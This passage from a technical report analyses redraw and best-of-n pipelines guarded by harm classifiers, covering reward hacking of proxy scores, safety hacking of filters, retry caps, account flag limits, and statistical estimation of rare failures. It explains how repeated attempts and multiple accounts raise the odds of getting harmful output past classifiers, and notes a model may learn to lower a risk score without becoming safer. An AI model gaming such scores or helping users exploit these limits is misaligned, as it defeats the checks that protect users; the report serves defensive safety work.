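Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their errors became dominant later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 responses to each prompt. The peak gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, so 500 times as much data gives a fairly modest improvement.

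Random noise in the proxy doesn't necessarily make the gold score fall. If true quality and the noise are both normally distributed, selecting by proxy score raises true quality by less than it raises the proxy score, but selecting from more completions still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to completions unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its score no longer predicts quality, and these completions correspond to the blind spot.

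Their gold model and proxies shared an architecture, and a real person's judgement may differ from a proxy's in ways this set-up can't capture. They also studied average quality, which can keep rising while a rare, serious failure becomes more common. The peak of their curve therefore isn't necessarily a safe n for a harm filter.

### Limiting n or softening the choice

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as a threshold beyond which true reward is lower although the proxy's score keeps rising. One remedy is to stop at that threshold. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n with an ideal n can be optimal, but only under strict conditions on how well the language model's samples cover the good responses, and that it suffers from reward hacking when n is large. A developer needs some measure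 of true quality to find the ideal n, and the blind-spot example suggests that one n won't suit every prompt.

The alternative is to soften the choice, so that a very good score makes a completion more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues propose such a method, based on rejection sampling, whose performance doesn't get worse as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by how often their output wins a head-to-head comparison. On that measure, best-of-n is still open to reward hacking, but a simple variant provably removes it, and earlier remedies are suboptimal.

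Choosing at random among the completions that pass a threshold is the weakest form of selection. In the blind-spot example, it would fail 8.3% of the time at n = 100, compared with 59.5% for best-of-n. But it ignores any useful information in the passing completions' scores, which is a disadvantage if the classifier ranks completions well.

### A safety filter followed by a quality ranking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a pipeline that filters completions with a safety classifier and serves the remaining one with the highest quality score. It proves that if the harmful completions that pass the filter are sufficiently over-represented among the highest quality scores, the failure rate approaches 100% as the number of sampled completions grows. This can happen even when the average errors of the safety classifier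 and the quality model are both tiny.

Wachi and colleagues ran a simulation in which 1 in 40 accepted completions was harmful. The harmful completions had lower true quality than the harmless ones, but the random errors in their scores were five times as large. The failure rate rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the failure rate fell to zero by 32 draws.

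They then tested the pipeline on 714 harmful prompts, sampling 256 responses to each from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The main filter was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. A different classifier, from HarmBench, labeled the served response as harmful or not. They compared two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, as rankers and also tried a second filter, Google's ShieldGemma.

| Filter and ranker | Failure rate, n = 1 | Failure rate, n = 256 | No harmless response accepted, n = 256 | Harmful response outranked harmless ones, n = 256 |
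|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns split the failures at n = 256 by cause. With one draw, every failure is a case where no harmless response was available. Drawing 256 nearly eliminates those cases, but the ranker can now choose a harmful response over a harmless one, so whether the result is better or worse than a single draw depends on the ranker. Beaver and Skywork ranked the same accepted responses, so the difference between their results isn't due to the filter.

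The failure rates exclude prompts for which the filter rejected every response. With ShieldGemma, these fell from 14.2% to 1.3% of all prompts as n grew, so the rise in failures is larger when measured as a share of all prompts.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a softer selection rule that limits how much a high score can raise a response's chance of being served. If the rule can at most double any response's chance, for example, it can at most double the harmful share, whatever n is. With Beaver, this kept the failure rate closer to that of choosing randomly among accepted responses. With Skywork, the rule failed on 8.7% of prompts at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n, because Skywork's top choices were safer than average.

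Another approach includes harm in the ranking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a multiple of a harm score from the quality score, and uses a small calibration set to choose the multiple. Among the tested methods that leave the language model unchanged, best-of-n with this combined score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. But if the harm model gives a harmful completion a low score, the penalty is small, and the completion can still rank first because of its quality score.

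### Do the results carry over to harm classifiers?

The mathematics still applies, because it depends only on how the scores rank the completions, but the measured failure rates don't carry over. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can look more helpful than a refusal, so a quality ranker may favour harmful completions that a harm classifier, trained to do the opposite, wouldn't.

A harm classifier may do better, because the harmless completion on a dangerous prompt is often a plain refusal, which should be easy to recognise. If refusals reliably get the lowest scores, best-of-n will return a refusal whenever it samples one, so a larger n is safer. This wouldn't help on prompts that the model almost never refuses.

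However, harm classifiers give some harmful completions very low scores. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found in *Jev-as-a-Reward* that the commercial classifier Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of those 30, when about 3 would be expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. The study doesn't compare these scores with those of harmless responses to the same prompts, and that comparison would determine which completion best-of-n keeps.

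Lee and colleagues also trained language models to produce responses that Jev scored as safe, and used another classifier to measure how much harm Jev confidently passed. That amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although in most of them it became a larger share of the remaining harm. It rose in both runs that used a pass-or-fail reward. These results are at most indirect evidence about best-of-n, because training changes what the model produces, while best-of-n only selects from it.

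In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew about 32 short completions from Llama 3 8B for each request and kept the one that a harm classifier, a small version of Llama Guard, rated safest. The attack success rate fell from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of requests and from 66.0% to 28.5% on another. If every request in the first set had an 89.7% chance of producing a harmful completion on each draw, and the classifier ranked completions perfectly, the rate would have fallen to about 3%. Some requests probably produced harmful completions almost every time, and the classifier may also have rated some harmful completions safest.

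This shows that best-of-n with a harm classifier can help at moderate n, but it doesn't rule out a rise in the harm rate at larger n. The paper also doesn't mention a separate judge. If Llama Guard was also used to judge which completions were harmful, drawing more completions could only lower the measured rate, and harmful completions it missed would never be counted as failures.

These two studies are the closest to the design in question, but neither measures it directly. Wachi and colleagues varied n and used a separate judge but ranked by quality, while Qiu and colleagues ranked by harm but didn't make clear what judge they used. A direct test would rank by harm score over a wide range of n and have people judge the results. It needn't take much labelling, because one large pool of completions per prompt can be reused for every smaller n. With a pool of 300, for example, the lowest-scoring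 of 30 completions drawn at random is among the pool's 30 lowest-scoring about 96% of the time, so people could skip labelling most of the other 270.

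## How many draws should a pipeline allow?

Whoever builds a redraw pipeline also has to choose the retry cap, K. With no cap and the example classifier (m = 1%, a = 5%), the pipeline serves a harmful completion on 51% of prompts with p = 0.99. A pipeline that draws once does so on 1% of them, but it also turns away about one ordinary request in twenty. Raising K reduces the share of ordinary requests turned away and increases the share of harmful completions served, but the two shares change at very different speeds.

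### The failure rate with a cap

The classifier rejects a draw with probability

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

The first term covers the harmful completions it catches and the second covers the harmless ones it rejects by mistake. The pipeline makes draw number k only if the classifier rejected all k − 1 earlier draws, which happens with probability r^(k−1). That draw is then harmful and accepted with probability pm. Adding up the K possible draws gives

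failure rate = pm(1 + r + … + r^(K−1)) = pm(1 − r^K) / (1 − r)

The prompt goes unanswered with probability r^K. As K grows, r^K approaches zero and the failure rate approaches F(p), the rate without a cap. When r is close to 1 and K is small, every term in the sum is nearly pm, so the failure rate is about K times the rate for a single draw.

| Retry cap K | Failure rate, p = 0.99 | Unanswered, p = 0.99 | Unanswered, p = 0.01 |
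|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 98% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 96% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 94% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 91% | less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 44% | 14% | less than 0.001% |
| No cap | 51% | 0% | 0% |

A low cap helps because the pipeline then leaves most dangerous prompts unanswered. The completions it does serve are no safer. For a prompt with p = 0.99, 51% of them are harmful whatever K is.

In this example, a second draw recovers 94% of the answers that a single draw loses on the milder prompt. Going from two draws to five recovers at most another 0.35 percentage points but more than doubles the failure rate on the dangerous prompt.

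How much that risk matters depends on how common dangerous prompts are. The next table shows what each extra draw adds for the ten million prompts from earlier, of which 99% are ordinary (p = 0.001) and 1% are dangerous (p = 0.99).

| Draw | Ordinary prompts answered on this draw | Failures on this draw | Ordinary prompts answered per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,395,694 | 1,089 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 478,617 | 976 | 490 |
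| 3 | 24,381 | 952 | 26 |
| 4 | 1,242 | 934 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 63 | 915 | 0.07 |

Each draw adds about as many failures as the one before, because nearly all the dangerous prompts are still unanswered, but it answers only about a twentieth as many ordinary prompts. A developer who thinks one failure is as bad as 10 lost answers should allow three draws. The limit falls to two draws if a failure is as bad as 100 lost answers, and to one if it is as bad as 1,000. If a failure is worse than about 8,600 lost answers, even the first draw does more harm than good, and the developer needs a better classifier or a safer model before serving anyone.

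These figures assume that a second draw gives an innocent user an independent 95% chance of acceptance. The false positives might instead all come from one ordinary prompt in ten, with a = 50% on each of those. The average false positive rate would still be 5%, but a second draw would recover only half of the lost answers, and five draws would still leave 0.3% of prompts unanswered. The story-writing model in Ziegler et al. was closer to this case, so a cap of two draws would have left many harmless stories without a next sentence.

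The cap also has less effect if the classifier's misses cluster on a few dangerous prompts, because those prompts usually fail on the first draw and the others never fail. Setting a low K would then lose answers and prevent almost no failures. Both kinds of clustering justify a higher cap than the simple formula gives, so a developer should measure them before choosing K.

### Refusing or changing course after a rejection

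In the two-group population, each rejection raises the odds that a prompt is dangerous about 19-fold, so by the third draw most of the prompts still being sampled are dangerous.

Refusing is the simplest response. A pipeline can also serve a fixed reply that the developer wrote and checked beforehand, such as a short explanation of why it can't help and where to look instead. A fixed reply has a harm probability of zero, so the failure rates in the first table still apply, and the user still gets a reply. This suits a chatbot better than a story-writing tool, because no fixed reply can continue every story.

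Another option is to lower p for the next draw by using a different model. In an earlier version of its help page on extra safety checks, OpenAI told users whose requests needed a further check that they could retry with a faster model, which might handle complex requests less well. If the danger lies in expert detail that only the stronger model can supply, the weaker model's completions are probably less harmful. But a weaker model may also refuse less reliably, so the developer has to measure p for the fallback model on the prompts that reach it, which are much more dangerous on average than ordinary traffic.

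A pipeline can also use several draws to test the prompt before it serves anything. Suppose it draws five completions and serves the first accepted one only if the classifier accepts at least four. With p = 0.99, this pipeline fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, because the classifier almost never accepts that many. With p = 0.01, it refuses 3.1% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a single draw. On these two prompts it is safer and less restrictive than drawing once, but it uses five times as much computation.

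However, the rule depends heavily on the classifier's errors being independent. If the classifier misses every harmful completion on a particular prompt, it accepts all five and the pipeline serves one. On an innocent prompt with a = 50%, the pipeline would refuse 81% of the time. Extra draws can show that the classifier often rejects completions for a prompt, but not whether those rejections are correct.

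### The best number of attempts in programming

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best cap on draws in their programming experiment, which used incomplete unit tests as the filter. They call a wrong program that passes the tests a false positive. In this report it would be a false negative, because it corresponds to a harmful completion that the classifier misses.

One study sampled at least 200 programs per task from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Programs that passed the filter were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these wrong programs would be submitted, so several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

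To find the best cap, K, on the number of attempts, the team gave each model one point for returning a correct program, deducted points for a wrong one, and gave nothing if no program passed within K attempts. The penalty ranged from 0 to 8 points. They averaged the score over 1,000 random orderings of the same samples and did not penalize computation, so only errors could limit the best K.

The best K was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning that even the first attempt did more harm than good.

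Their model with easy and hard tasks shows why the best number of draws is so low. The table uses their measured values for Llama 3.1 8B and gives the chances for each attempt, assuming the tests rejected all earlier ones.

| Attempt | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | Correct programs per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
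| 4 | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, since a third is more likely to return a wrong program than a correct one. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is more than about five times the benefit, the best number is zero. Stroebl and colleagues found that zero was best for almost all the models they studied when the harm was ten times the benefit.

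The Code Llama and Command models, whose errors build up slowly, had a much higher best K, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was low. Stroebl and colleagues had no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in any particular use, so the low values of K depend on a penalty that the developer has to supply.

A second draw should help more in a harm filter than in their experiment. Their tests never reject a correct program, so a second attempt helps only if the first program was wrong. A harm classifier sometimes rejects a good completion, and a second draw can replace it.

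*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that correct answers reached by flawed reasoning persisted as models drew more samples, and were more common on harder problem sets.

### Closing an account after repeated flags

A retry cap limits the number of draws per request, but it doesn't stop a user from submitting the request again. The developer can limit repeated attempts by counting how often the classifier rejects a user's completions and closing the account after s of these *flags*.

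Each attempt, with one draw, has three possible outcomes. A harmful completion gets through with probability pm, the classifier flags the attempt with probability r, or the user receives a harmless completion and nothing changes. The third outcome only delays the other two, so the chance that at least one harmful completion gets through before the account collects s flags is

1 − (r / (r + pm))^s

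At p = 0.99, this is 1.0% for s = 1, 9.6% for s = 10 and 63% for s = 100.

The harm probability p has little effect on the result. If the classifier has no false positives, p cancels and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − m)^s. Milder requests get fewer harmful completions through, but they also draw proportionally fewer flags. A user who makes 1,000 attempts at a request with p = 0.1 has a 63% chance of success if nothing stops them. If the developer closes the account after ten flags, the user gets about 70 attempts and a 6.7% chance. ASR@N has no such limit and keeps rising for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

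The limit fails if the classifier misses everything on some request, because that request never produces a flag. The limit also applies to each account separately. A user with ten accounts that each close at the first flag has the same 9.6% chance of getting a harmful completion as a user with one account that closes at the tenth. With a hundred accounts that each close at the first flag, the chance rises to 63%. On average, an attacker triggers about 99 flags for each harmful completion, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

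A temporary suspension is even weaker. If every ten flags led only to a one-week suspension, a patient user could collect about 520 flags in a year and would almost certainly succeed.

### Innocent users who trigger flags

If s is low, innocent people lose their accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts. In 1,000 of them, users keep sending dangerous requests until they succeed or lose access. The other 999,000 belong to innocent users who make 100 requests each. The classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of these innocent requests, which is the refusal rate Anthropic reported on production traffic for one of its classifier systems.

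| Flags before closure, s | Dangerous accounts that succeed first | Innocent accounts closed, false alarms spread evenly | Innocent accounts closed, false alarms on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 49,000 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 96 | 0 | 280 |

If false alarms are equally likely for everyone, waiting for a third flag before closing an account prevents nearly all the wrongful closures but lets another 20 dangerous accounts succeed. This trade-off is as favourable as allowing a second draw for an ordinary prompt.

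The last column assumes the same number of false alarms, but concentrated among the 1% of innocent users whose requests trigger them 5% of the time. Waiting for the third flag then helps very little, and waiting for the tenth (s = 10) still closes 280 innocent accounts. This column is probably more realistic, because a chemist or a security researcher asks about the same sensitive subject day after day. At the 26% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on hard chemistry questions, a student would reach ten flags after about 38 questions.

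A developer can reduce these errors by counting flags within a fixed period, since false alarms otherwise add up until every active user reaches the limit. The developer can also have a person review the account before closing it. If ten rejected completions look harmless to the reviewer, they are evidence of classifier error rather than misuse by the user.

### What developers publish about their limits

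OpenAI and Anthropic both describe stops of this kind, but their published guidance doesn't specify how many flags trigger one. In *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, OpenAI says it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the customer a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model.

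A customer may have thousands of users, so OpenAI recommends that developers attach a stable identifier for the individual user to every request. OpenAI can then block one user instead of the whole organisation. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, an application with 10,000 innocent users making 100 requests each would collect about 500 false flags, far more than any sensible limit for one person.

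OpenAI blocks individual identifiers for high-confidence violations and says it currently can't undo a block. It also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves the defence against multiple accounts largely to them. Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a user's flags could be counted separately unless the developer supplies the same identifier to each.

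The rules for hacking-related requests are more forgiving. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. It may temporarily withdraw access past certain undisclosed thresholds. If the developer supplies user identifiers, OpenAI can limit this to the individual user, after warnings and a human review. Users who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal.

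For ordinary accounts, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change course, but continued violations may lead to further restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules and bans accounts for repeated violations. For companies that use its API, Anthropic bases warnings on thresholds for the whole account.

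Keeping the flag limit secret makes it harder to evade, because a user who knew that the tenth flag closed an account could stop at nine and switch to another account. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how much protection the limit provides or how many innocent users it catches.

The published totals don't give a false-alarm rate for harmful requests either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. About one appeal in ten succeeded, and the successful appeals equal 0.4% of the number of bans. Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as registering from an unsupported country, and some people who lose an account by mistake never appeal.

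Developers may also want honest users to try again. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that people with a permitted request narrow its scope and resubmit it if the system withholds the answer. A developer who gives this advice can't treat every retry as a sign of bad intent, and needs to allow for retries when choosing s.

### Setting the limit in advance

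Drug makers face a similar temptation when a sample from a batch of medicine fails a laboratory test, because they can keep retesting until they get a pass. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for industry, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), describes firms that did this and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific and objectionable.

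It recommends that firms write down the maximum number of retests beforehand, choose it on scientific grounds such as the test's variability, and not adjust it in response to the results. The procedure should specify when testing ends and the firm evaluates the batch. If the results are still unsatisfactory, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

In a redraw pipeline, the prompt corresponds to the batch, and each completion is a sample from it. The analogy to retesting is inexact because a retest measures the same material again, while a redraw produces a new completion. The FDA treats taking new samples from a batch separately from retesting, but it also expects firms to follow a predetermined procedure when they do so.

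The prompts that use up every draw include a disproportionate share of the dangerous ones, so a developer who raises K whenever too many prompts go unanswered gives those prompts more draws. It is safer to choose K and s from test data, weighing the measured drawbacks of setting each too high or too low, and to change them only after new measurements.

Under the guidance, a later pass gives no scientific basis for discarding an earlier failure unless the investigation finds a laboratory error, and the firm has to consider all the results together. In one of the FDA's examples, a batch narrowly fails its first test and then comfortably passes seven retests, and the firm might still release it after a full investigation. A standard redraw pipeline, by contrast, serves the first completion the classifier accepts, even if the classifier has just rejected the previous 50.

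## How can a very low failure rate be estimated?

To choose a retry cap or a flag limit from test data, a developer needs to know how often the pipeline fails, but a good pipeline may fail too rarely for an ordinary test to show any failures. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will produce about one harmful output a day. A test of 10,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures from that model.

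### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs n randomly chosen user prompts through the whole pipeline and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance equals 5%, which is about 3/n. A test of 3,000 prompts with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

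In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how many people under 18 a shop's age-estimation software should have to catch without a miss. The number of trials needed for confidence c is

ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes about 60 trials with no failures. A rate below 0.5% takes about 600, below 0.2% about 1,500, and below one in a million about three million. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so supporting the one-in-a-million claim would then take about 4.7 million trials in total.

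To have a good chance of passing, a pipeline needs a failure rate much lower than the one the test is meant to establish. If it fails on one in a million prompts, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. If it fails on one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

The same bound applies to the false-negative rate, m, except that each trial is a harmful completion. Showing that m is below 0.1% requires testing the classifier on 3,000 harmful completions without a miss. If 1% of the model's completions are harmful, the developer has to sample and judge about 300,000 to find that many.

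The developer should also fix the classifier and its threshold before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues instead chose the threshold afterwards, making it just strict enough to catch every under-age person in the test set, and they acknowledge that this can make a system look more reliable than it is. Retraining a classifier on the misses and rerunning the same test is worse, because a result with no misses may show only that the classifier has learned those examples.

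### New prompts or more completions?

The 3/n bound requires independent trials. The failure rate can differ between prompts, as long as the developer draws each prompt at random from the same population. But 100 completions from one prompt are not 100 independent trials of the pipeline, because they all share that prompt's harm probability.

Suppose a developer can sample 10,000 completions, and 0.1% of all completions are harmful. The table shows the chance of seeing no harmful completions if every prompt has p = 0.1%, and the chance if one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm and the others never do.

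| Prompts × completions from each | No harm seen, harm spread evenly | No harm seen, harm on one prompt in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.005% | 99% |

A developer who saw no harm and used n = 10,000 in the formula would put the rate below 0.03% in every row. But in the last row there may be as few as 10 independent trials, which gives a bound of about 26%.

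For an average rate, new prompts are always the better use of a fixed number of completions. With L prompts and J completions from each, the variance of the estimated average is

V/L + W/(LJ)

where V is the variance of p between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p). Drawing more completions from the same prompts reduces only the second term.

Rewording a prompt can change p enormously, so even many draws from one version of a request are little help in estimating p for the others. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to the open model Phi-4, the estimated harm probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings.

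However, one completion per prompt can't show how p varies, and both redraw pipelines and repeated attempts depend on that variation. Some of the samples must therefore be repeated draws from the same prompt. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request estimated the distribution of success rates almost as well as 1,000. Adding requests continued to improve their estimates, because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of requests. On real data, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error of their forecasts from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9.

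With 100,000 completions, a developer might draw one from each of 50,000 prompts and then another 50 from each of 1,000 of those prompts, chosen at random. The first half gives the average p, and the second half shows how p varies between prompts. Any prompt whose 50 completions are all harmful needs more draws, because its p could be anywhere from about 94% to 100%, and over that range the example classifier's failure rate with unlimited redraws runs from about 15% to 100%.

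### Measuring a small p with fewer draws

Estimating a harm probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of completions from a single prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*. They draw completions from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often, then weight each completion by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

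For example, suppose half of 1,000 completions from the altered model are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each of the 500 then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful completion. The total is 0.1 in 1,000, so the estimate is p = 0.01%. On the test sets, the method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many completions as plain sampling to produce matching estimates.

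To use this method, the developer needs access to the model's internal weights and an altered model that can produce every kind of harmful completion that the original can. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift the budget towards unfinished completions that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

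### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Knowing p exactly for every test prompt doesn't account for riskier prompts that appear only in a larger sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to forecast the risk from such prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled output shows a particular behaviour. When the behaviour is harmful, this is the harm probability, p.

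A query's probability of producing a harmful output, p, can be small but measurable even if none of its sampled outputs was harmful, so a test with no failures still provides information about risk. The queries with the highest p matter most at scale. If 99,999 queries each have p = one in a billion and one has p = 50%, nearly all the risk comes from that one query, and a random sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it.

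The forecast extends the trend among the highest values in the sample. Jones and colleagues first convert each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise be crowded near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

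log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope, a, is negative. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they find the ψ at which the line gives a share of 1/n, then convert that ψ back to a probability.

Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the riskiest query's log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. Log p has gone from −8 to −6, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it again gives a forecast of 10^(−4.5), or about one in 32,000, for the riskiest query in 10,000. Applying it once more gives 10^(−3.4), or about one in 2,400, for the riskiest in 100,000.

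Jones and colleagues use these forecasts to estimate three kinds of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The worst-query risk, the share of queries above a threshold, and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 100,000 queries has a failure probability of p = 0.01%, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query is above a 1% threshold, but the aggregate risk is over 99.99%.

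For a redraw pipeline, the behaviour frequency at a very high threshold is the most useful of the three. The example classifier's failure rate with unlimited redraws passes 50% at about p = 0.99, so the share of prompts with p above 0.99 roughly indicates how often the system fails. Jones and colleagues tested thresholds only up to 0.9 and forecast the language model's behaviour without an output classifier.

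### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Sampling enough outputs for every query would have taken too much computation, so the team measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

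The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler "log-normal" baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low in 72%.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by one order or less, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. The method is therefore usually close but sometimes very wrong, and a developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is close. Using more evaluation queries improved the forecasts, but the average error was much the same with 90,000 queries in the deployment set as with 10,000.

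Estimates of the other two measures were also more accurate than the baseline's. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for behaviour frequency, compared with 3.7 for the baseline, and 1.3 for aggregate risk, compared with 2.5.

The probability of one sentence is only a proxy for harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 outputs per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range of probabilities, because with 100 outputs the smallest non-zero estimate of p is 1%.

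All these results assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The deployment sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, so the results don't cover forecasts from thousands of queries to billions.

### Tests of the method since

Real user prompts have been harder to forecast. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low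 for another 2,050 prompts.

They explain that the forecast holds only if the scores keep following the line beyond the evaluation set and the evaluation set contains the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in deployment. Drawing the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution doesn't guarantee the second condition. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten of them. A random evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

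The forecast can also be too high. For a similar offensive-word score on one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The deployment set was always ten times as large as the evaluation set. They suspect that the highest scores were approaching a ceiling while the line kept rising, but their checks couldn't confirm it. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed margin.

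Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, one version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer needs a separate measurement to check the result.

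Angell and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting it for new kinds of request.

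### When the judge makes mistakes

At large N, even a judge that rarely raises false alarms can badly distort the results. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless completions. If a model gives 1,000 harmless completions to a request, the chance that the judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A study of many such requests would report an ASR@1,000 of about 63% even though the model produced nothing harmful.

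| Share of harmless completions wrongly flagged | False ASR@100 | False ASR@1,000 | False ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the judge wrongly flags a share w of harmless completions and misses a share v of harmful ones, the measured per-attempt success rate is

θ(1 − v) + (1 − θ)w

This can't fall below w, however safe the model is. False alarms at a constant rate therefore push ASR@N towards 100% as N grows, even if the model would always refuse some of the requests.

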